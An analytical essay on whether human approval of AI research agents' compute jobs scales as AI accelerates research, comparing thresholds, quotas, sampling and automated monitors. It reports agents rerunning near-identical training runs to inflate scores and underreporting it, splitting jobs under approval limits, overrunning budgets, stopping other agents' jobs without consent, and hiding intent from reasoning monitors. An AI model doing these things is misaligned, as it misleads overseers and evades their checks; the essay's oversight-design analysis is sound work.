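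Outsiders can check little of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid revealing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. The 80% figure is the hardest for readers to check because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Even so, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most details about AI technology and its risks have come from the companies themselves, so a partly redacted outside assessment is an improvement.

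### The factor-of-two threshold

Whether the speedup is above or below two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with the automation of research as a plausible cause.

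Anthropic and METR have disagreed about the size of the research speedup for most of 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a survey of model use with a small sample and overly coarse questions. In August, Anthropic's next report put the speedup below a factor of two, with less confidence (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

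The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

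In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's strongest criticism is of how Anthropic presented the uncertainty.

Crossing the threshold could overload the people who approve jobs, depending on how agents speed up research. If progress doubled because agents ran many more experiments, the same people could have several times as many jobs to approve, but they might have no more than before if agents instead chose better experiments.

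### How much faster researchers work

The 1.9 measures how fast models improve. Researchers may have sped up by much more, because their labour is only one of the things that improve a model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a measure of researcher speedup called "serial labor acceleration". At a value of 4, a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and having employees who do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI.

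Cotra estimates this number from METR's result in three steps. The first starts from the fact that models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. If s is the share of earlier progress that came from methods, the required factor is

1 + 1 ÷ s,

which gives 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. This matches Cotra's own estimate of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

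In the second step, she assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate of improvement in methods is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra compute, labour must then speed up by the square of the required factor, or about 4 to 9 times. In the third step, she accounts for easy improvements running out sooner when research moves faster, and gets roughly 10 times. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12 times.

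Other estimates from 2026 are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the eightfold rise in code merged by Anthropic's engineers and concluded that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. This estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

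Some of the gap reflects better models, since Cotra's estimate is the most recent. The rest probably comes from differences in what the methods measure, and from Cotra's assumption that Anthropic's experimental compute grew no faster than before. A labour speedup of 2x to 10x is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026, though the upper end is quite doubtful.

### Approval as a share of the research cycle

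The first test of whether approval is workable compares it with the rest of the research cycle, the time from one idea to the next. Suppose approval takes a share h of the original cycle, and everything else becomes a times faster while approval takes as long as before. The total speedup is then

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ a).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

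If a research cycle takes 40 hours and approval takes two of them, approval's share of the cycle, h, is 5%. Doing the other 38 hours of work twice as fast shortens the cycle to 21 hours, so research is 1.9 times as fast (the match with METR's figure is a coincidence). Doing that work ten times as fast shortens the cycle to 5.8 hours, so research is only 6.9 times as fast. The two hours of approval limit the total speedup to 20 times, however fast the agents get. The table gives the total speedup for several values of h, with approval's share of the new cycle in brackets.

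| Approval's share of the original cycle | Rest 2 times as fast | Rest 5 times as fast | Rest 10 times as fast | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 (2%) | 4.8 (5%) | 9.2 (9%) | 100 |
| 5% | 1.9 (9.5%) | 4.2 (21%) | 6.9 (34%) | 20 |
| 20% | 1.7 (33%) | 2.8 (56%) | 3.6 (71%) | 5 |

A lab would probably call approval unworkable well before reaching the limit in the last column. One possible cutoff is when approval takes half the cycle, so that removing it would double the pace of research. This happens when the rest of the work is a = (1 − h) ÷ h times as fast. That is 19 times as fast at h = 5%, for a total speedup of 10, but only 4 times as fast at h = 20%, for a total speedup of 2.5. A share of 20% is quite possible where agents work at night, since the average overnight wait in the earlier example was nine hours, a fifth of a 45-hour cycle.

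The formula exaggerates the effect of approval if other parts of the cycle also stay slow. Writing code faster, for example, doesn't shorten a training run. Suppose running experiments and human judgement take 40% of the original cycle and don't speed up, approval takes 5%, and the remaining 55% becomes ten times as fast. Research as a whole then becomes only about twice as fast. Approval takes 10% of the new cycle, and removing it would speed up research by 11%, compared with 53% if everything except approval had become ten times as fast. So even if a lab's researchers work ten times as fast, the lab may have only a modest reason to drop approval.

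### What agents fail to do on their own

How much of the cycle stays slow depends partly on whether agents can do a whole project without people. Epoch AI tested this with InnovationEval, in which an agent has to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The technique to match was SDPO, which trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

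Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised parts of the paper, scored highest but fell short of SDPO.

This is compatible with METR's result. Epoch AI tested agents working alone on one difficult problem, while METR measured a company where people choose the problems and can correct the agents. Owen and Bye also tested older models than the ones Anthropic now uses internally. But Epoch AI's result suggests that, at least until recently, people had to supply much of the judgement in a research cycle, and that part doesn't speed up tenfold.

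Checking the agents' conclusions took time as well. When they made little progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Per-job approval might have revealed the pattern, because the reviewer would have seen the same request repeatedly. But a hurried reviewer approves near-identical jobs fastest, and since there are good reasons to repeat an experiment, a reviewer would have had to ask why the agent wanted another run.

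### When reviewers run out of hours

The second test is whether people have enough hours to review the jobs. Let S be the research speedup relative to October 2026, and suppose the number of jobs grows as S^b. If b is 1, the number of jobs grows in proportion to the speed of research. If b is 0.5, a fourfold speedup doubles the number of jobs, and if b is 0, the number stays constant.

In the earlier example, approval took 3.8 hours of each researcher's day at October's running time. If researchers have H hours a day for reviews, they run out when

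S = (H ÷ 3.8)^(1 ÷ b).

With all eight hours available, the limit is 2.1 for b = 1 and 4.4 for b = 0.5, and there is no limit for b = 0. The table shows other arrangements, all with four jobs per agent-workday.

| Time for reviews | b = 1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours a day, ten minutes per job | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Four hours a day, ten minutes per job | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| Four hours a day, batches of ten similar jobs | 3.8 | 14 |
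| Four hours a day, two minutes per job | 5.3 | 28 |

The second row is more realistic than the first, since few labs would employ researchers to review jobs all day. In that row, a further speedup of 5 to 11% uses up all the time available for review. The last row is technically workable, but it depends on reviews so short that they would miss many bad jobs. Reviewing jobs in batches raises the limit without necessarily making reviews careless, provided the jobs are similar.

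The two tests also interact, because reviewers take longer to answer as they become busier. Suppose a researcher who does nothing but review runs six agents during office hours. Each agent works for 104 minutes on average, including the time its experiments run, then submits a job and stops until the researcher approves it. Reviews again take ten minutes on average. This is a standard queueing problem, usually described with machines that break down and wait for a single mechanic. The table shows what happens as the 104 minutes get shorter.

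| Speed of the agents' other work | Mean time to approval | Approval's share of the cycle | Jobs approved per day | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in October | 16 minutes | 13% | 24 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 24 minutes | 31% | 38 | 1.6 |
| Ten times as fast | 50 minutes | 83% | 48 | 2.0 |

Agents that work ten times as fast make this researcher's projects only twice as fast, because the researcher can't approve more than 48 jobs a day. Better agents, or more of them, would then add almost nothing. The first test alone, with approval fixed at 16 minutes, gives a total speedup of about 4.5 for the same agents, which is too high.

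### What determines the number of jobs

The exponent b has a large effect on these results, but nobody has published a measurement of it. Two figures already mentioned give a rough upper estimate. Agent running time per researcher at OpenAI grew elevenfold, while Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast. If both figures described the same lab over the same period, and jobs grew in proportion to running time, b would be about 3.7. Researchers who review for eight hours a day would then run out of time at S = 1.2.

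Jobs have probably grown much less than this, because each one needs chips. If research compute grows as S^c and the average job shrinks as S^(−d), the earlier equation for the number of experiments gives

b = c + d.

If a lab's research compute and average job size both stay constant, b = 0. Its research can still speed up if its agents make fewer mistakes or choose better experiments, as the best model did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. If the lab instead expands its compute in proportion to its research speed and keeps the average job size constant, b = 1.

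The average job size can vary enormously. The OpenRSI Index, an early-stage benchmark on which agents try to improve on human recipes for building models, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 GPU-hours per run. If runs of this size filled the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, nine full-time reviewers could approve them all. If agents used 5% of the cluster for half-hour runs on single chips, approving their jobs would take 5,000 reviewers.

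Scarce compute therefore limits the number of jobs only if the jobs can't get much smaller. Jobs must have some minimum useful size, because a tiny experiment is weak evidence about a large model. But in the funnel described earlier, doubling the number of experiments at the smallest size would nearly double the number of jobs while adding less than 1% to the compute. This is the main reason to expect a fairly high b, even at a lab that can't get more chips.

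### Whether compute limits the speedup

Scarce compute could also hold back research itself, so that S never becomes large enough to overload the reviewers. Researchers disagree about how far faster labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a standard model with equal weights, research progresses at a rate of

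(½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ σ,

L is labour and C is compute for experiments, both relative to their starting levels. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C, which is the version Cotra uses.

If labour becomes ten times as productive while compute stays the same, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 3.2 times at σ = 1, and 4.3 times at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour could not make research more than twice as fast. If σ is well below 1, a lab that can't expand its compute will soon be short of chips, possibly before it has more jobs than its reviewers can approve.

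The case for a low σ is that an idea is worth little until someone tests it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is of little use without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. InnovationEval illustrates the second point, since its agents used thousands of GPU-hours and discovered almost nothing. The case for a higher σ is that good researchers need fewer or smaller experiments to learn the same thing. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favours a higher σ. But as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how METR ruled them out.

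Tadepalli also thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%. In a rough calculation where labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect, which makes AI's share 44% (55% of 80%).

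This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's conclusion about training compute, because a company can expand its experiments without training its main models on more chips. Extra compute would also help reconcile the estimates of labour speedup. If methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before but labour is only twice as productive, Greenblatt's model requires about 3.3 times as much experimental compute as the old trend would have provided. Without extra compute, labour would have to be 5.3 times as productive. But Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives, and confirming it would require data on how the company divides its compute.

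Which explanation is right matters considerably for reviewers. If labs expand their experimental compute along with their agents, as Tadepalli expects, they can run more jobs of the same size and b is about 1. He concludes that his analysis supports regulations that restrict research compute. Such restrictions would also slow the growth in approval requests, though agents could partly get around them by running smaller jobs.

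If compute stays fixed instead, doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour in Greenblatt's model. If each unit of labour still launched as many jobs as before, there would be 3.5 times as many jobs, each on average 28% of the former size, and b would be 1.8. A shortage of chips can therefore make the approval problem worse if labs respond by having more agents run smaller experiments.

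### A range of answers

If each review takes ten minutes, each agent-workday produces four jobs, and reviewing is limited to four hours a day, per-job approval becomes unworkable at about October's pace of research for any b of 0.5 or more. If researchers can approve similar jobs in batches of ten, the limit rises to about 4 times October's pace for b = 1 and about 14 times for b = 0.5. The limit therefore varies from about 1 to 14 times October's pace under assumptions that are not extreme.

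A different number of jobs per agent-workday could shift the whole range. With one job per agent-workday instead of four, researchers without batching could keep up until research was about 4 times as fast as in October, if jobs grew in proportion. With twenty, they would already need 19 hours a day, and per-job approval would have become impossible some time ago.

If a lab has its own researchers review small jobs one at a time, approval most likely becomes unworkable somewhere between October's pace and about twice that pace. This assumes that October's running time at OpenAI is typical of leading labs and that b is around 1 or higher, which seems more plausible than a lower value because small jobs need so little compute. The limit could be much higher for a lab whose agents mostly run long experiments, or for one that requires approval only for large jobs.

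If the number of jobs hardly grows, the limit is approval delay rather than reviewers' time. Approval that took 5% of the original research cycle would take half of the shortened cycle once research was ten times as fast as before AI assistance. Approval that took 20% would reach half at 2.5 times. METR's figure of 1.9 times is already fairly close to 2.5, though its baseline period included some help from AI. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. A lab on that path would pass every limit given here within months.

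## Budgets, quotas and automated checks that can replace per-job approval

A lab that can't approve every job can still control its agents by approving only the large jobs, giving the agents an allowance, checking some jobs after they finish, or having software check every job. The table shows who decides under each arrangement, when they decide, and what nobody sees.

| Replacement | Who decides | When | What goes unseen |
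|---|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold, a job size above which a person must approve | A reviewer, for large jobs only | Before the job starts | Every job below the threshold |
| Discretionary budget, an amount the agent may spend as it chooses | A manager or project lead | Once, before the work begins | Which jobs the agent runs |
| Standing quota, a budget that renews each day or week | Whoever set it, perhaps months ago | Once | Which jobs the agent runs, and whether the project still needs the quota |
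| Review of a random sample | A reviewer | After the job has finished | All jobs outside the sample |
| Automated review of every job | A monitor, with people answering its alerts | Before, during or after the job | Whatever the monitor fails to flag |

### A day of 1,000 jobs

Suppose the agents in one research group submit 1,000 jobs in a day. The sizes are invented but follow the funnel described earlier. As before, the costs assume $2.50 per GPU-hour, $500 per hour of a reviewer's time and ten minutes per review.

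| Jobs | GPU-hours each | Total GPU-hours | Share of compute | Cost of the chips | Cost of reviewing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 80% | $250,000 | $830 |
| 90 | 200 | 18,000 | 14% | $45,000 | $7,500 |
| 900 | 8 | 7,200 | 6% | $18,000 | $75,000 |

Reviewing all 1,000 jobs would take 167 hours, or 21 people working full time. With an approval threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours, one person can review the ten largest jobs, which use 80% of the compute, in under two hours. Lowering the threshold to 100 GPU-hours raises coverage to 94%, but there are then 100 jobs to review, which takes two people all day.

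If the aim is to save compute, it makes sense to require approval only for jobs above a size threshold. Reviewing the ten largest jobs pays for itself if it prevents the waste of a third of one percent of their compute. For the 90 medium jobs, review has to prevent the waste of a sixth of their compute. For the 900 small jobs, it can't pay for itself, because the review costs four times as much as the compute they use.

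The 7,200 GPU-hours a day that remain unapproved still equal 300 GPUs running round the clock, a sizeable cluster for a university department. Over a month they add up to 216,000 GPU-hours, enough for 21 of the largest jobs.

A threshold is also much less effective against harm than against waste. If 1 job in 500 is bad whatever its size, as in the earlier example, the group submits two bad jobs a day. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad jobs they see would stop 1.6 a day by reviewing everything. Reviewing only the largest 100 jobs each day covers 94% of the compute but 10% of the bad jobs, so the reviewer would stop about one every six days.

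### Splitting jobs and capping the total

An agent can get around a size limit by dividing a large job into small ones. If only jobs above 100 GPU-hours need approval, an agent can split a 10,000 GPU-hour job into 100 equal jobs and run them all without approval. A comparison of many settings is easy to divide because its runs are already separate. A single training run is harder to divide because each piece has to load the model saved by the previous one, so the pieces must run one after another. A 10,000 GPU-hour training run takes ten hours on 1,000 chips, but more than four days when divided into 100 one-hour pieces that use 100 chips each. Using more chips per piece would shorten the pieces to a few minutes, but starting each one might then take as long as the training.

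Agents may split jobs without intending to avoid review. Short jobs fit into gaps in the schedule and lose less work if a chip fails. An approval rule adds another reason to split, since a large job might wait 100 minutes for a decision while a small one starts at once. An agent that tries to finish quickly could settle on sizes below the threshold because those jobs return results sooner. Nobody has published data on whether research agents do this.

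A lab therefore needs a cap on total unapproved use as well as a limit on each job. If the threshold is T and agents submit n jobs below it, they can use up to

n × T

If only large jobs need approval, agents can split one into any number of smaller jobs that run without it. A daily cap on GPU-hours limits the total however the agents divide their work. For example, if normal use is 7,200 GPU-hours a day, a cap of 9,000 leaves 1,800 spare. A split job of 10,000 GPU-hours would then take six days and use up the whole cap on five of them, which someone might notice. A tighter cap would give more protection but would also stop ordinary work more often.

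A compute cap has to apply to a project or a person, not to each agent. Otherwise an agent with an allowance of 500 GPU-hours could start 49 subagents with the same allowance, for a total of 25,000. The cap also has to cover every kind of job. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models, most of the freed chips went to other models. Agents with a cap only on training runs might likewise shift work to model tests or data processing.

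The scheduler should enforce the cap itself. Suppose ten agents each check the balance, see 1,000 GPU-hours left and submit a job of 800. Each job fits within the balance, but together they use 8,000. The scheduler can prevent this by deducting each job's maximum GPU-hours when it accepts the job and returning any unused hours when the job ends.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested this problem on a small scale. A team of three agents, one planning, one running commands and one checking the results, shared a limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded it in all five attempts. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four of five attempts. When the software refused the 21st command, they stayed within the limit every time, and their average progress on the task did not fall. The hard limit was bound to hold, so the more useful result is that showing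 the total helped so little. Five attempts per version are too few to estimate exact rates, but they suggest that a budget stated only in the agents' instructions is unreliable.

### Government purchase cards

Governments have decades of experience with a similar combination of an approval threshold, a standing quota and later review. US federal agencies give many employees charge cards for small purchases, partly because the paperwork for a cheap item could cost more than the item. Each card has a limit per purchase and usually a monthly limit. Below the "micro-purchase threshold", the cardholder can generally buy without seeking competing offers. An approving official checks the card statement afterwards.

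Federal rules forbid cardholders to split a larger purchase to stay under the limit, but auditors have repeatedly found split purchases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found them at Army and Navy units in the early 2000s. Review after the purchase was often weak too. In 2008 GAO estimated that 41% of card purchases across the government lacked proper authorisation, independent confirmation that the goods had arrived, or both.

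GAO reviewed small purchases again in 2017 and found little evidence of fraud, although documentation was still incomplete. If research jobs are similar, most unapproved small jobs will be harmless, but the records a lab relies on to confirm this will have gaps.

A lab should be able to detect split jobs more easily than an agency can detect split purchases. An auditor has to infer from dates and suppliers that invoices belong together, whereas a lab can see in its scheduler's log which jobs share code, data or a saved model. The lab could add up related jobs automatically and apply the approval threshold to the total. A cardholder who splits a purchase breaks a known rule and can lose the card, but an agent may not have been told about the rule, and the lab would have to decide whether the agent's user should have known.

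### Budgets for projects

With a discretionary budget, a person approves compute for a whole project instead of for each job. Suppose a manager gives the agents in the example 100,800 GPU-hours for two weeks of small jobs, or 7,200 a day. Even if each budget decision takes two hours, the 26 decisions in a year take 52 hours, while approving the 900 small jobs one by one takes 150 hours a day.

A standing quota of 7,200 GPU-hours a day allows the same use with a single decision. Over a year, that decision authorizes 2.6 million GPU-hours, worth about $6.6 million. The manager saves 50 hours of work but has 25 fewer occasions to ask what the last two weeks of experiments found. That seems worthwhile only for routine jobs such as nightly tests.

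Even with a budget, somebody has to decide which jobs to run. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when agents make that decision among themselves. In the simulation, 4 to 16 researchers each gave an agent a queue of jobs to finish overnight. The agents shared a token budget that was too small for all the jobs, and they could submit, shrink or stop jobs, including each other's. They had to work out what mattered most from the researchers' opening messages, which described deadlines and consequences. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result.

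| Who manages the budget | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per researcher, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per researcher, unable to send messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse, partly because many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also scored lower when they spent more of the budget on work they didn't finish. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per night, while Opus 5 never did. Nights with such interference usually scored higher than nights without it in the same scenario, so the interference may have been efficient, but a researcher whose experiment was stopped overnight would probably not have welcomed it.

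Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the score at every team size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In a related test, agents shared the machines that check code before a release. Teams told the priority order and which change to drop reached 97% of the best possible value, compared with about 80% for ordinary teams.

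None of these arrangements included a person who approved jobs, so the study doesn't show whether per-job approval would have done better. The budget was also in tokens, not GPU-hours, and each simulation lasted one night. But the study does identify a limitation of budgets, which cap how much the agents may use but don't stop them from using it on less important jobs. A person who approves jobs can refuse those. A manager who replaces approval with a budget should probably write down the order of priorities, or assign one agent to apply it. Separate quotas for each researcher would stop agents from competing for the same budget, but one researcher's quota might then go to trivial jobs while another's urgent job waits.

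*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which human operators chose little besides the hardware, budgets and research topics. The design left coding, debugging and editing to the agents. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly by training or examining language models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The agents were careful in some respects. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. When other agents recomputed the main findings from the saved output files, they confirmed every claim they tested. The agents were much weaker at choosing what to study. In continual learning, which involves teaching a model new things without erasing old ones, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with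 90% of human papers accepted at major conferences.

The comparison is harsh on the agents' studies because only the conference papers had passed a selection process. The experiment also didn't include a group whose jobs needed approval. Still, it suggests that agents can run small experiments within a budget for months, and that the people who set the budget may need to use the time they save to choose better questions.

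### Reviewing a random sample afterwards

Reviewing jobs after they finish delays nothing, and the reviewer can take as long as necessary. In the example, a random 5% of the 900 small jobs is 45 jobs, or seven and a half hours of review. At the usual rates, the reviewer finds a bad job about once every 14 days but can't stop it because it has already finished.

Sampling is much better at finding repeated faults. If one badly instructed agent submits 50 bad jobs, the chance that the reviewer finds at least one is

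1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^50,

or 87%. A single bad job has only a 4% chance. Sampling also works well alongside an approval threshold, because splitting a job makes it more likely to appear in the sample. If an agent divides a large job into 100 pieces, the chance that at least one of them is in the 5% sample is over 99%. The reviewer would still have to recognise it as a piece of something larger, which is easier if the log links related jobs.

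Finding no bad jobs in a sample is weaker evidence that bad jobs are rare than a lab might hope. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 job in 500 is bad, reviewers would need to check about 1,500 jobs and find nothing wrong. At 45 jobs a day, that would take about 33 days, even if reviewers never overlooked a bad one.

Later review has one clear advantage over approval before launch, because reviewers can see the results. Some of the worst mistakes in the experiment with 936 agents were misinterpretations of the results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a service refuses requests that come too fast, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Approval before launch could not have caught these mistakes, because the jobs themselves may have been reasonable.

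A lab should probably sample whole experiments instead of single jobs, because some problems are visible only across several runs. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, some agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well, and no single run would have looked suspicious.

### Automated review of every job

An automated monitor can check every job without making people wait for a colleague's approval. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two monitors that Anthropic used during a 28.7-hour run in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions offline. Each agent worked in its own isolated sandbox with no internet access.

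People chose the goal and supplied some of the material, including 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (intermediate results) from an earlier proof. They also made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. After that, no researcher steered the work, though the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left. The run totaled nearly 3,600 agent-workdays. If agents had submitted four jobs per agent-workday for approval, as assumed earlier, one person would have needed about 300 working days to review them.

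The case is good evidence that agents can do a lot of work with software in place of human approval. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a lab can use a proof checker to verify a proof but has no comparable tool to verify that an experiment was sound. Anthropic calls the run a toy experiment, and the agents also had little opportunity to cause damage outside their sandboxes.

The sandboxes also served as a kind of quota. More than half of Anthropic's runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own small machine kept any one agent from using up resources the others needed.

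OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the best published figure for monitoring overhead, roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and notes that it varies substantially between workloads. Detectors that use little compute first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

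The 20% applies only to the compute used for monitored work. In August OpenAI required this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and whenever models at or above Sol's level use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute this covers. If monitored inference took up a tenth of a lab's chips, monitoring would add 2% to the lab's total compute.

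In the 1,000-job example, monitoring would cost at most 25,040 GPU-hours, or about $62,600 a day, and only if every job consisted entirely of monitored inference. Human review of every job would cost about $83,000. Which is cheaper for a given job depends on its size. A human review costs $83 regardless of size, while monitoring at a 20% overhead costs $4 for an 8-GPU-hour job and up to $5,000 for a 10,000-GPU-hour job. The two cost the same at about 167 GPU-hours. A lab saves money by using a monitor instead of human review for smaller jobs, but review adds so little to the total cost of larger ones that there is hardly any reason to leave it out.

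However, the monitor and the reviewer check for different things. OpenAI's investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, so a harmless but pointless experiment would presumably pass. The reviewer also sees the plan before the job starts, while a monitor can keep checking after it has started.

Monitoring a running job is useful only if someone can stop it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that then halts the model's output within 35 seconds. The whole process can therefore take about an hour. By then, a run of 10,000 GPU-hours on 1,000 chips would have used a tenth of its compute, and an 8-GPU-hour job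 on eight chips would have finished. To prevent anything, a check on a small job has to happen before the job starts or work within minutes.

Human reviewers then deal mainly with the jobs the monitor flags, so false alarms matter as much as missed bad jobs. Forkast reports that Claude Code's automated approver blocked about 0.4% of benign commands and let through about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. With those error rates and the example's 1,000 jobs a day, two of them bad, a monitor would flag about four good jobs a day and miss one bad job about every three days. A person could review the flagged jobs in an hour, and the miss rate is slightly better than a careful person reviewing all 1,000 jobs would manage under the earlier assumptions. A monitor would probably do worse on jobs than on commands, because experiments are more complex.

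A less accurate monitor is nearly useless. The agents in Maier's account founded a journal whose automated referees handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A monitor with these rates would flag about 625 of the day's 1,000 jobs to catch one or two bad ones. This estimate is pessimistic because the corrected drafts openly mentioned their remaining weakness, which made them harder to judge than an ordinary good job.

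Checks worked better when they included reading the code. The journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions and found that each paper's claims differed from what its code did. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. A monitor for research jobs should likewise examine each job's code.

Even good monitors have limits. A monitor built on the same kind of model as the agent may share its blind spots, as the agents' referees did. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives accurately, and The Next Web quotes earlier OpenAI research which found that monitoring this reasoning "can cause a model to hide its intent". A monitor that judges each action separately can also miss a harmful task split into innocent-looking parts. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes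 a case where Anthropic's monitoring failed for this reason. As with size limits, the remedy for splitting is to assess related jobs together.

A monitor also needs its own budget. The referees at the agents' journal once stopped work because their credit had run out. If monitors and research agents draw on the same allowance, a busy day of experiments could use up the money needed to check them.

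### Why quotas tend to grow

A lab's cautious quota may become several times as large within a year, partly because an unused allowance looks wasteful. If a team uses 60% of its quota, a manager may give the rest to someone else, so the team has a reason to use all of it and then ask for more. Government budgets provide good evidence that people avoid leaving an allowance unspent, but not that the allowance then grows. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week during the rest of the year. Technology projects bought in that last week also got lower quality ratings.

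Agents also earn larger quotas through a good record, which can be less informative than it looks. Suppose 1 small job in 100,000 causes a serious accident. Agents that run 900 small jobs a day then have a 76% chance of going a month without a serious accident. A manager could take that month as a reason to double the quota, although it would be only somewhat more likely if the risk were ten times lower. The evidence that people relax controls in this way is indirect. Most Claude Code users have loosened their approval prompts at some point, but the published figures don't show whether good experience was the reason.

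A quota is also easier to raise than to enforce. If a team reaches its quota every afternoon and asks for an exception, the manager has to refuse about twenty times a month or agree once to a higher quota. If the quota rises by 20% each quarter, it doubles in a year without anyone having decided to double it.

This third reason is mostly an argument from incentives, but the history of the purchase-card limit is consistent with it. That limit, called the micro-purchase threshold, rose from $2,500 in 1994 to $15,000 in 2025, while consumer prices only slightly more than doubled. For civilian agencies, a single law raised it from $3,500 to $10,000. The increase may have been sensible, since the old limit required a lot of paperwork for cheap goods.

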